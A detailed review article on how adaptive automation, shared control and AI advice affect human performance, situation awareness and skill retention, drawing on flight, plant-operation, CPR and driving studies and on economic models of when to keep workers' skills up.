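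The pilots tracked significantly better with 15-second intervals than with 60-second ones, although the researchers had expected the fastest switching to be the most disruptive. Fuel management and responses to the gauges did not differ significantly. The pilots rated time pressure and mental effort higher with the shortest intervals, but these differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Scallen and colleagues conclude that the pilots tracked better but worked harder to do so.

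Pilots in the 15-second condition probably tracked better because their manual spells were short, not because fast switching improves performance. Manual and automated spells were always the same length, so these pilots never had to track for more than 15 seconds at a time. When the researchers compared only the first 15 seconds of each manual spell, the advantage disappeared. Pilots in the longer conditions started just as well but got worse as the spell went on.

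One reason might be that the computer left the moving crosshair near the target when it handed over the task. Frequent handovers would then keep resetting the error to a low value. To separate the effect of switching from the effect of short manual spells, the researchers would have had to vary the lengths of the manual and automated spells independently.

In the first 15 seconds after taking tracking back, pilots tended to manage the fuel less well when tracking was hard, though this result also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The trend did not appear when the researchers averaged over whole conditions. This is weak evidence from six people, but it illustrates how averaging over ten minutes, as in the 1991 experiment, could hide a brief problem.

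Five of the pilots completed a questionnaire afterwards. Most said that automating tracking reduced their workload, but they found the constant changes moderately distracting. Three said they could not immediately track at their best, and two of them said they recovered fairly quickly. According to the paper's abstract, excessively short cycles disrupt performance. The pilots' comments and ratings provide some support for this conclusion, but their tracking scores do not.

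The researchers recommend a minimum time before a task can change hands again, so that the machine and the pilot don't keep passing it back and forth. A two-threshold rule that requires two consecutive minutes of poor performance has much the same effect. The experiment doesn't show what the minimum should be, since it compared only three intervals, all of a minute or less.

Another experiment in Morrison's collection found signs that switching at intermediate intervals hurt performance. In some sessions participants decided when to automate tracking, and in others the computer followed a pattern taken from another participant's choices. Each automated spell lasted two minutes. People switched between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session, and those with more switches did worse on every measure that applied. Automation slightly worsened performance overall, but less so when people controlled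 the switching themselves.

These results were preliminary, and other things varied along with the number of switches. Because every automated spell had the same length, people who automated tracking more often also spent less of the session doing it by hand. When people controlled the switching themselves, they may also have used automation more often because they were already struggling. The results give designers a reason to avoid frequent switching, but not a reliable estimate of how much harm it does.

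### Situation awareness

Noticing that the computer has missed a malfunction is only part of situation awareness. An operator could catch every stray pointer and still lose track of the fuel. Several papers in Morrison's collection suggest that automation's effect on awareness depends on which task the machine runs. They distinguish *stable* tasks, in which a signal always means the same thing, from *dynamic* ones, in which its meaning depends on what else is happening. A stray pointer always calls for the same key press, whereas whether a pump should be running depends on the tank levels and the other pumps.

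According to the guidelines the Navy researchers drew from this work, automating a dynamic task rather than a stable one brings a larger improvement in performance on the remaining stable tasks, but a larger loss of overall awareness. They reason that people who stop making the decisions in a dynamic task also stop updating their mental model of it. If so, a manual spell with the fuel system could improve a pilot's grasp of the situation more than one with the gauges.

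The overview in Morrison's collection seems to confirm this, reporting that returning tasks to people for ten minutes improved supervision of all three, with apparently greater gains for dynamic ones. But the researchers who ran the experiment it cites say that participants always did tracking and fuel management by hand, and that the computer ran only the engine task. The idea is reasonable, but testing it still requires an experiment in which the computer runs the fuel system and then hands it back.

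There is also little direct evidence that alternating control improves situation awareness. The studies that De Greef and Arciszewski cite for it include the 1996 experiment, which tested how well people detected automation failures, and one by Scallen and colleagues, which measured task performance, workload, mood and fatigue, but not awareness. The dial-reading test in Bailey and colleagues' EEG experiment comes closer to measuring awareness, but that experiment had no group whose automation never changed, so it can't show whether switching itself helps.

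Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* presents broader and more recent evidence, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People's trust was also healthier when the system adapted to events or to the person's state and made the changes transparent. These findings suggest that the benefits extend beyond a flight simulation from the early 1990s. But they concern adaptive automation in general, including systems that take work away from overloaded people, so a designer can't determine from them how long a manual spell should last or how soon to repeat it.

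The type of work may matter too. Brian Hilburn, who studied the effect of adaptive automation on mental workload, notes that the early evidence for better monitoring came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. In those tasks, a person who looks at the right gauge at the right moment can usually see that something is wrong. But someone who supervises a machine's decisions may look at every one and still miss a bad one, because spotting it requires working out what the decision should have been.

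## Whether periodic manual work preserves skill

A short period of manual work can make people better monitors for a while, but Bainbridge worried about what operators can still do by hand after months or years of monitoring automation. A one-day simulator study can't test this, so the evidence comes mainly from airline pilots who had used automation for most of their careers and from experiments in which students learned a task and tried it again weeks or months later.

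### Which skills fade

In a classic 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year, and had spent about three-quarters of their total hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which handles most of the navigation.

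To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots fly with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), and by hand without one. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During arrivals flown by hand without the flight director, pilots made errors on 15% of speed assignments, compared with 8% on autopilot, and on 10% of altitude assignments, compared with 2% on autopilot. These differences were not significant.

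Pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they made errors on 38% of speed assignments. The researchers described these skills as "largely intact", which seems fair for routine flying but generous for that busier phase.

The pilots then flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without the flight management computer, using older radio beacons to navigate. The table shows how often they made a significant error.

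| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 6% |
| Flying to the beacon | 6% |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 16% |
| Setting the final approach course | 25% |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 44% |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 19% |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 38% |

Only one of the 16 pilots made no errors. Nearly all of them could still operate the beacon equipment. They made their errors when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

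Pilots also struggled with faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of failures. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 69% checked it against the other altimeters, and 75% strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

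Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who regularly navigated without the computer. Their results therefore show which skills were weak, but not how much skill the pilots had lost. Some of the weak skills may simply be harder than holding an altitude. But all 16 pilots had received considerable training in beacon navigation, and none still practised it.

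The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their cognitive skills by closely following what the automation does. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), though with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A distracted pilot may also make more mistakes during the test without having forgotten anything.

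Pilots can fly manually without practising the skill that needs it. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but only two also switched off the flight director. The other nine were still following its steering commands, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, pilots who practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the simulated failures no better than those who did not. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

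Pilots who take the controls for ten minutes while the computer keeps navigating would therefore be practicing the skills that fade least. These results give more reason to hand navigation back to pilots than to hand back the controls.

Procedures may also need practice sooner than physical control. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a 1972 experiment by Sitterley and Berge with a simulated spacecraft. People performed procedures much worse after one month without practice, but their continuous control of the craft declined only moderately in the first three months.

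### The flight-planning experiment

The closest direct test of whether alternating between manual and automated work preserves a skill used flight-planning calculations. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), a master's thesis supervised by Michael Dorneich at Iowa State University, reports the experiment in full. Pilots Volz interviewed beforehand thought calculation and estimation were especially likely to decline without practice.

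Her participants were undergraduates with no experience of flight planning. They learned to use an E6-B, a hand-operated calculator that works like a circular slide rule, and had to pass a practice test without errors before the first trial. In each trial they answered six questions, such as how far an aircraft travels in 1 hour 40 minutes at 110 knots. The five trials were two weeks apart, and 46 of the 59 students finished.

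Volz randomly assigned the students to three groups:

- The *manual* group used the E6-B in every trial.
- The *alternating* group used the E6-B in trials 1, 3 and 5, and a tablet version that did the calculations in trials 2 and 4.
- The *automation* group used the E6-B in trials 1 and 5, and the tablet in the three trials between.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with an asterisk for trials on the tablet.

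| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90%* | 45% | 95%* | 47% |
| Automation | 78% | 95%* | 97%* | 97%* | 37% |

All three groups did significantly worse in the last trial than in the first. The automation group declined more than the manual group, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The alternating group's decline did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

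The groups' scores in the last trial did not differ significantly. This can happen even when one group has declined more, because measuring each person's change removes some of the variation between people that can hide a difference in final scores. The alternating group finished 10 percentage points ahead of the automation group, but the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points behind to 33 points ahead. The experiment therefore can't show whether going back to the E6-B in the third trial helped, and it doesn't rule out a large benefit.

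*An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (Volz, Yang and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account of the experiment, describes the alternating group as declining less than the automation group. The averages are consistent with this, but the tests in the thesis do not confirm it.

The results for workload and speed were clearer. The table shows the average workload rating and completion time in the first and last trials, when every group used the E6-B.

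| Measure | Manual | Alternating | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, first trial | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Workload rating, last trial | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Minutes taken, first trial | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Minutes taken, last trial | 6.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 |

In the last trial, the alternating group reported significantly lower workload than the automation group (p = 0.008), as did the manual group. The automation group also took significantly longer than the manual group, while the alternating group's time did not differ significantly from either. The experiment's best evidence for occasional manual work is therefore that it made returning to the manual method less taxing. That could matter to an operator who has to take over during a failure while dealing with other problems.

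#### Why even the manual group declined

The manual group's results complicate the idea that practice preserves skill. Its accuracy fell by 20 points in the first two weeks and then barely changed. These students did the task by hand every time, so automation can't explain their decline.

Volz suggests that a lack of feedback may explain this result. She deliberately did not tell students after each trial how they had done, so someone who misread the E6-B in the second trial could repeat the mistake in the next three. The students had also learned the method in a single session, and their scores in the first trial probably reflect what they could remember minutes after the lesson.

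The timing of each group's first return to the E6-B fits this explanation. The manual group scored 53% after two weeks, the alternating group 45% after four and the automation group 37% after eight. Much of the loss came early, and the decline seems to have slowed after that. Once students went back to the E6-B, their scores held roughly steady, so doing the task by hand may have stopped further loss without restoring what they had forgotten.

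*Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, the journal version, concludes that using automation did not provide the practice the skill needed. That is reasonable, but manual work without feedback did not keep students at their original level either. A system that hands work back could use De Greef and Arciszewski's parallel calculation to provide feedback, showing the machine's answer once the person has finished.

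#### What the comparison leaves open

Either the amount of practice or the time since the last attempt could explain the differences between the groups. By the last trial, the manual group had already used the E6-B four times, most recently two weeks earlier. The alternating group had used it twice, most recently four weeks earlier, and the automation group once, eight weeks earlier.

The students were also novices, so their results may not apply to a pilot who has done these calculations for years. The experiment tested only part of the skill that the interviewed pilots considered important. The pilots described using a tablet for exact figures and making a rough estimate to check them. Volz scored the students' own answers but did not ask them to spot an implausible answer from the tablet.

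Volz's thesis also gives two different first scores for the automation group, 95% in the text and 78% in the tables. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because she reports an average decline of 40 points elsewhere and the group finished at 37% or 38%. The 95% matches the group's score in the second trial, so she may have copied it from there. Using 95% would make automation look much more damaging than it was.

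### How much practice is enough

One 30-minute refresher can prevent some skill loss, according to Frank and Kluge's *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018). They recruited 240 engineering students in Bochum, Germany, 80 for each of three experiments, and analysed data from 226. The students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into purified water and gas, which meant setting valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes.

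In the first experiment, the procedure was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, students also had to choose the final steps according to a temperature reading. In the third, they carried out two sequences at the same time.

Students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week they had one of three refreshers or none, and in the third they started up the plant without help. The refreshers were *practice* (four start-ups with the manual available), a *skill test* (one start-up without the manual), and *symbolic rehearsal* (computer exercises about the procedure, such as putting its steps in order, without running the plant). The table shows how many litres of purified gas the students produced on their first attempt in the third week.

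| Procedure | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 207 | 135 | 113 | 83 |
| Steps that depend on temperature | 106 | 160 | 1 | 19 |
| Two sequences at once | 294 | 159 | 157 | 44 |

The groups without a refresher had averaged 337, 396 and 490 litres in the first week, so they seem to have lost most of the skill in two weeks. The comparison exaggerates their loss, because Frank and Kluge took each student's best result from four attempts in the first week but only the first attempt in the third. Even so, a single practice session one week after training did not bring students back to their original level.

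Taken together, the refreshers significantly increased production and reduced mistakes for the fixed sequence and for the two sequences at once. They did not significantly improve either measure for the procedure that depended on temperature. That test averaged all three kinds of refresher, though, and symbolic rehearsal had almost no effect on production. Students who had run the plant as their refresher produced far more than those without a refresher, but their results varied widely.

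Across the three experiments, practice reduced mistakes more than the skill test did. The practice group had four attempts and a manual, while the skill-test group had one attempt and no manual, so the difference may come from the amount of practice rather than its form. Frank and Kluge still suggest that the skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. They report about 30 minutes for both sessions, although the start-up takes only a few minutes.

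When a task returns to manual control, the operator usually runs it once and without instructions, which is closer to the skill test in these experiments than to the practice session. The results give some reason to let operators repeat a procedure several times when it comes back to them, and to keep the instruction manual within reach.

#### Practice over six months

Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) came closer to testing how often people need practice. For *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, they trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft at the right pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tilt to either side). Each person completed 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days.

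The researchers then divided them into three groups with similar performance. One had no practice for six months, another had five runs after three months, and the last had five runs after two months and five more after four. All three groups completed 25 runs at six months. The table gives the average tracking error in degrees, taken from curves the researchers fitted to the results.

| Practice before the six-month test | Pitch, end of training | Pitch, start of test | Roll, end of training | Roll, start of test |
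|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.77 | 2.09 |
| Five runs at three months | 1.32 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.76 |
| Five runs at two months and five at four | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 1.92 |

People who had practised twice did best, but those who had not practised at all did nearly as well, and those who had practised once did worst. None of the differences between groups was significant. Each group had 12 or 13 people, so one person could noticeably affect the average. After all 25 runs, one participant in the group that practised once was still performing considerably worse than at the end of training.

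Wijlens and colleagues favour short, frequent refreshers, for two reasons. Only the group that practised twice started the six-month test with error that was not significantly worse than at the end of training. Five runs also brought people back to their earlier level after two months, but not quite after three. Both reasons rest on comparing a significant result in one group with a non-significant result in another, which is weaker evidence than finding a difference between the groups. The researchers call for at least twice as many people in each group.

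The results are more informative about how tracking skill fades. When people first returned, their error had risen by an average of 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 degrees in roll, whether they had been away for two, three or six months. All three groups still performed far better than when they started training. This suggests that skill declines fairly quickly at first and then levels off, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

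People also relearned the task quickly. Training had taken two and a half hours of tracking, but by the end of the six-month test, after less than 40 minutes of tracking, no group was significantly worse than it had been at the end of training. Relearning may be a better use of time than practising throughout the six months if the work allows a warm-up, which an emergency takeover near the ground does not.

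Thorough initial training may reduce the need for refreshers. Gawron describes a 1963 experiment with a tracking task in which rehearsal helped people who had trained for a few days but had no effect on those who had trained for ten. If the same applies at work, an operator who ran a plant by hand for years may need less practice than one who learned the manual method in a short course and then went straight to supervising.

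### How often work should come back

None of these experiments had people supervise automation for months while researchers varied how often it handed a task back to them. The flight-planning students used a tablet between manual trials, but only for nine weeks, and the Delft participants just stopped doing the task.

Research on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) has tested practice frequency more directly, because health workers must be ready for emergencies that many of them rarely see. *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students' Transfer of Performance* cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which monthly practice on a manikin led to better performance than practice every three, six or twelve months.

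Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between training every three months and every six, with overall scores of 96% and 95%. They conclude that training every six months may be enough. Compression depth scores differed more, at 83% and 75%. The confidence intervals overlapped, but more frequent training may still have a real advantage.

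Reviews of this research generally favour frequent practice but don't agree on an interval. In *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining for the care of children, studies with at least monthly sessions reported better results than those with less frequent ones. As little as two minutes a month showed some promise, but frequent sessions can lead to high dropout rates, according to the review. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* also supports spaced practice, but reports that many studies had short follow-ups and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

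Plant operators can't simply copy the monthly practice schedule used for CPR. Chest compressions are a short physical routine that varies little, whereas diagnosing a plant fault may require different reasoning each time. Operators also see the process every day and may retain some of the skill by following what the automation does, as Casner and colleagues suggest.

The CPR studies do offer a useful design. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes an experiment in which 475 nursing students had four practice sessions, randomly assigned to be a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Because everyone had the same number of sessions, the amount of practice could not explain differences between the groups. An experiment on automation could likewise vary the time between periods of manual work while keeping their number fixed, then test everyone without the automation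 after an equal delay.

Older military evidence suggests that occasional practice may not fully replace regular work. Gawron describes a 1967 study by Caines and Danoff of 176 American military pilots. Some flew as part of their duties, while others did only *proficiency flying*, meant to keep them in practice. The proficiency flyers had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to landing, and those who had been flying this way for two years or more had the most. The largest problems were in tasks that required processing a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. The pilots were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

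## Weighing performance now against skill later

Withdrawing help usually lowers performance now but may improve unassisted performance later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more the person learns without help and how much work they will eventually do alone.

Suppose a trainee inspects 100 machine parts a week for cracks. She judges 90 correctly with a computer's help and 60 without it. A week with help raises her unassisted accuracy by 1 percentage point, and a week without help raises it by 4. If she works the week without help, she makes 30 more mistakes that week but three fewer in every 100 parts she later inspects alone. She has to inspect 1,000 parts alone to make up for the 30 extra mistakes.

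Suppose an inspector performs worse for a week in order to build her skill. If she will soon work without the computer, her extra skill makes up for the loss in ten weeks. If she will have the computer for all but 2% of inspections, this takes almost ten years, and the extra skill will probably have faded by then. But mistakes may do more harm when the computer is down. If each one does 20 times as much harm, her extra skill makes up for the loss in about six months.

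A designer can write this choice as a weighted sum:

value = (1 − λ) × performance now + λ × unassisted performance later

The weight λ ranges from 0, where only today's results count, to 1, where only what the person can later do alone counts.

### Why constant help can impair learning

In research on movement, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed one explanation for the trade-off in 1984, the *guidance hypothesis*. Feedback after every attempt shows learners how to correct the next one, so they perform well during practice. But they may come to depend on the feedback and never learn to detect their own errors, in which case their performance drops when it stops.

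In one experiment in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (Winstein and Schmidt, 1990), people learned to move a lever in a set pattern. One group saw their error after every attempt. The other saw it after half the attempts on average, often at first and rarely by the end. The next day, without feedback, the group whose feedback had faded reproduced the pattern more accurately.

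The faded group's feedback was reduced gradually, but the group also got less feedback overall, so the comparison doesn't show that fading itself helped. Later experiments on reducing feedback have had mixed results. The hypothesis is still a good reason not to judge a form of help by how well people perform while they have it.

### Proximal State Nudging

The problem may be worse under *shared control*, in which a person and a machine act on a task at the same time and the system combines their inputs. A driver who turns too late may still get round a corner because the car corrected her, and she may conclude that her timing was right.

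One recent attempt to design shared control for learners, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), describes a car that helps a student with one skill, such as steering, and moves on to harder manoeuvres as she improves. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, added learning to the calculation that chooses the car's next action. Their method starts from a standard *blended policy*:

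blended policy = α × expert's policy + (1 − α) × student's policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and α is the level of help. With an α of 0.6, if the student turns the wheel 10 degrees and the expert controller would turn it 20, the car turns it 16.

The method then estimates the *learnability* (φ) of each *state*, which for a car includes its position, direction and speed. The estimate comes from a simple subtraction:

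gap = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

Reward is a score for doing the task well, such as driving a fast lap. The system takes the difference between a student's reward with help and without it, and rescales that to a value, φ, between 0 and 1. The idea comes from Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the distance between what a student can do alone and with help. Srivastava and colleagues expect φ to be low when the task is so easy or so hard that help makes little difference.

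To choose an action, the system compares several short paths the car could take and scores each one:

score = w₁ × average φ along the path + w₂ × task reward

The weights w₁ and w₂ were both 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose the usual racing line has an average φ of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, while a wider approach has an average φ of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6. The racing line scores 0.55 and the wider approach scores 0.65, so the system nudges the student toward the wider approach, where she will have to practise recovering.

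Finally, the system reduces its help in states with high learnability:

α′ = α(1 − φ)

With an α of 0.6, a φ of 0.75 reduces the help to 0.15, while a φ of 0.1 leaves it at 0.54. Srivastava and colleagues reason that students can connect a result to their own actions only when the machine contributes little.

#### The simulation

Proximal State Nudging was first tested in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. The learners were programs that improved by trial and error. After 300 attempts, programs trained with this method landed successfully without help more often than programs trained with three other forms of shared control or programs that practised alone. They also crashed far less during training than the programs that practised alone.

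The researchers set α at only 0.1 because more help did not improve the programs' assisted performance and made them perform worse without help. The results, averaged over ten runs, show that the method can work for a program with a known way of learning, but people may learn differently.

#### The driving studies

Srivastava and colleagues then ran two driving-simulator studies with 30 people in each, mostly university students. In each study, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blended control at an α of 0.8, and ten alone.

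In the racing study, participants drove two laps without help, then two practice laps, then two more without help. In the parking study, participants parked twice without help, practised four times, then parked four more times without help, twice from a familiar starting angle and twice from a new one. The table compares the Proximal State Nudging group with the other two groups.

| Outcome | Compared with blended control | Compared with practice alone |
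|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in lap time | About five times as large (significant) | Smaller (significant) |
| Racing: improvement in smoothness and similarity to an expert's path | Larger, but not significantly | Larger (significant) |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Low in both groups | Less than half as many (significant) |
| Parking: improvement in time and collisions | Larger, with strong evidence mainly for the new angle | Larger, with strong evidence mainly for the new angle |
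| Parking: collisions during practice | More (significant) | Less than 60% as many (significant) |

The clearest benefit of assistance is that it makes practice safer than driving alone. The results for learning are less consistent. In the racing study, participants were asked to improve their lap times, and those who practiced alone improved most. The researchers suggest that these drivers concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving.

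The headline figure, a gain up to seven times the gain with blended control, comes from parking at the new angle. Ratios like this can mislead, because if one group barely improves, a modest gain in the other looks many times larger. With ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The researchers also compared several outcomes, so one or two of the significant results could be due to chance.

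Even if the gains are real, it is unclear what caused them. The method changes where the student drives and also reduces the help she gets, so she may learn more just because the car does less. In the racing study, the method also drew on five expert routes, while the blended controller followed one. A fairer test would add a group that gets the same average amount of help but no nudging toward particular states.

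The help also did not adapt to each driver's progress. The researchers estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and kept those estimates fixed for the hour, so the system could give less help at a difficult corner but could not detect when a particular driver had mastered it.

### Learnability or need of help

The gap between assisted and unassisted reward measures how much help improves performance now. It measures learnability only if people learn most where help makes the most difference.

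That may often be true, but there are clear exceptions. Suppose a student driver's car starts to skid and needs correcting faster than any novice can react. The expert controller prevents a crash that the student alone could not, so the gap is large. Yet the student may learn nothing from practicing the skid for an hour. Such a state gets a low φ only if the helper also fails, which a good helper rarely does.

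Vygotsky was also thinking of a child who solves a problem with guidance. At an α of 0.8, the machine provides most of the control, so success with its help is weak evidence of what the student is nearly able to do alone. To measure learnability directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to practise in different states and compare how much each group's unassisted driving later improved.

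The participants in these studies were learners with no existing skill to lose, and they took their final test soon after practice. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would slow an expert's decline, although the paper's title refers to reducing "skill atrophy". Srivastava and colleagues say that longer studies should test retention.

The tapering rule could give experts the most help even though they need it least. An expert drives nearly as well alone as with help, so the gap is small, φ may be close to 0, and the rule would then leave α almost unchanged. If the system updates its estimates, it will reduce the help once the expert's unassisted driving has worsened enough to widen the gap. A method meant to prevent that loss of skill would also have to account for the time since the expert last drove unaided.

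### Overriding only costly mistakes

Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) presents an earlier method, Stochastic Q Bumpers, which responds to the learner's mistakes. As Srivastava and colleagues describe it, the system compares the expected total reward after the learner's chosen action with that after the expert's. If the difference is above a threshold, the system may substitute the expert's action, with a probability that increases with the difference.

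Suppose the threshold is 10 points. If the learner's choice would lose her 5 points, the system lets her make the mistake and see what happens, but if it would lose her 60, the system will probably step in.

At a corner where help makes a big difference, Proximal State Nudging reduces it, while the bumpers may intervene more often because mistakes there have serious consequences. Reducing help makes sense in a simulator, where a crash does little harm and the driver may learn a lot from it. On a real road, a designer would want something like the bumpers as well.

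Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning in several domains, including a complex flight-control task. But their method needs an accurate value for every possible action, which is much easier to calculate for a game than for a real car. It also assumes that the learner improves in the same way as a particular kind of learning program. In the Lunar Lander simulation, it produced less unassisted skill than Srivastava and colleagues' method, Proximal State Nudging, but Srivastava and colleagues tested their own version of Bragg and Brunskill's method.

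### Choosing when to show advice

The same trade-off arises when a computer gives advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to choose how much advice to show. People had to decide which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, given details such as age, health and goals. For each question, the system could offer one of four kinds of support:

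- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who received different kinds of support at random. They used these answers to work out which kind was best in each of 64 situations. The situations differed in the topic of the question, whether the AI's advice was correct, the person's initial knowledge and recent record on the topic, and their *need for cognition*, a measure of how willing people are to think hard when they don't have to.

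They defined "best" as the highest value of the weighted sum at the start of this section, with accuracy on the current question as performance now and accuracy on a later question without AI as skill later. Suppose a recommendation leads to 85% accuracy now and 60% later, while an explanation alone leads to 70% both times. The recommendation scores 0.85 − 0.25λ and the explanation scores 0.70, so the system should give the explanation when λ exceeds 0.6.

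In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies trained for accuracy consistently improved it, but the policy trained for learning did not consistently improve learning. In the smaller experiment, the learning policy beat the accuracy policy only among people with a low need for cognition. The larger experiment did not replicate this result, so it may have been due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues partly blame a weak signal. In their training data, each test had only one question per topic, with two possible answers, so someone who knew nothing would be right half the time. If people who understand the topic answer correctly 90% of the time, a right answer multiplies the odds that someone understands it by only 1.8. They also suspect that none of the four kinds of support reliably improves learning, in which case even a perfect rule for choosing among them would achieve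 little.

The accuracy results are probably better than a real system could achieve. The policies could withhold bad advice because they used the actual correctness of the AI's advice, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on an uncertain estimate.

### How often practice is due

For someone who already has a skill, the trade-off becomes a question of timing. Each practice session costs some output, and each month without one costs some skill. If a skill loses a fixed proportion r every month, the time until practice is due is

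months = ln(minimum skill / skill after practice) / ln(1 − r)

Suppose unused skill falls by 10% a month and has to stay above 80% of its full level. The person then needs to practice about every 2.1 months (ln(0.8) / ln(0.9)). The table shows how this interval changes with the rate of loss and with how fully practice restores the skill.

| Monthly loss | Practice restores skill to 100% | Practice restores skill to 90% |
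|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 months | 2.3 months |
| 10% | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 20% | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

If a practice session leaves people slightly below their best, the next one is due in half the time, so how well they practise matters as much as how fast they forget. The formula also assumes a constant rate of loss, but participants in Wijlens and colleagues' tracking study lost skill quickly at first and then levelled off. If a skill levels off at 85%, practice is never due, but if it falls to 75% in the first three weeks, a person practising every two months is below the minimum most of the time.

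Regulators already set such intervals. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a US rule that an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

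A skill that faded by 10% a month would be down to 73% of its original level after three months, but the skill of landing an airliner could fade much more slowly. Regulators count practice directly, and they also require reactor operators to pass an operating test every year.

### When a firm lets skill go

Recent economic models describe when a firm would pay to maintain its workers' skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms the worker when it functions but sometimes fails. The firm chooses the worker's *engagement* (h), from 0 if the AI does everything to 1 if the worker is fully involved.

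Let s be the share of a standard workload the worker would complete correctly alone, c the share the AI completes when it works, and f the probability that it fails. When the AI works, output is c + δh(s − c), where h is the worker's engagement and δ is how much influence the worker has. Engagement lowers output in this case because s is below c. When the AI fails, output is s.

Engagement also changes the worker's skill:

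next s = s + (1 − f)[h(ℓf + e) − e](c − s)

Here ℓ is the rate of learning and e the rate of erosion. Skill holds steady when h equals e / (ℓf + e). In one illustration, the researchers set e to 0.3 and ℓ to 0.5. The worker then needs an engagement (h) of 0.57 to keep her skill if the AI's failure rate (f) is 45%, and 0.98 if it is 1%. This follows from the assumption that people learn partly by handling failures, so a more reliable AI gives them fewer chances to practise.

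The model covers two periods. In the first, the firm chooses a target skill level by weighing better output during future failures against lower output now and the higher wages that skilled workers earn. It then engages each worker just enough to reach the target, if possible. In the second period, the firm has no reason to build skill because no later period follows.

In the same illustration, the AI completes half the workload when it functions in the first period, and its failure rate falls from 45% in the first period to 35% in the second. The formulas give a target skill level of about 0.25. The firm fully engages workers whose skill is below about 0.22 and ignores those above 0.29. A worker who starts at 0.40 falls to 0.38, and the firm does nothing because she is still above the target. If the firm expected the AI to fail 10% of the time or less in the second period, it would engage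 nobody.

Those failure rates would be very high if they covered only outages, but Singh and colleagues count as a failure any occasion when the AI cannot do the work by itself, which could include a large share of unusual cases.

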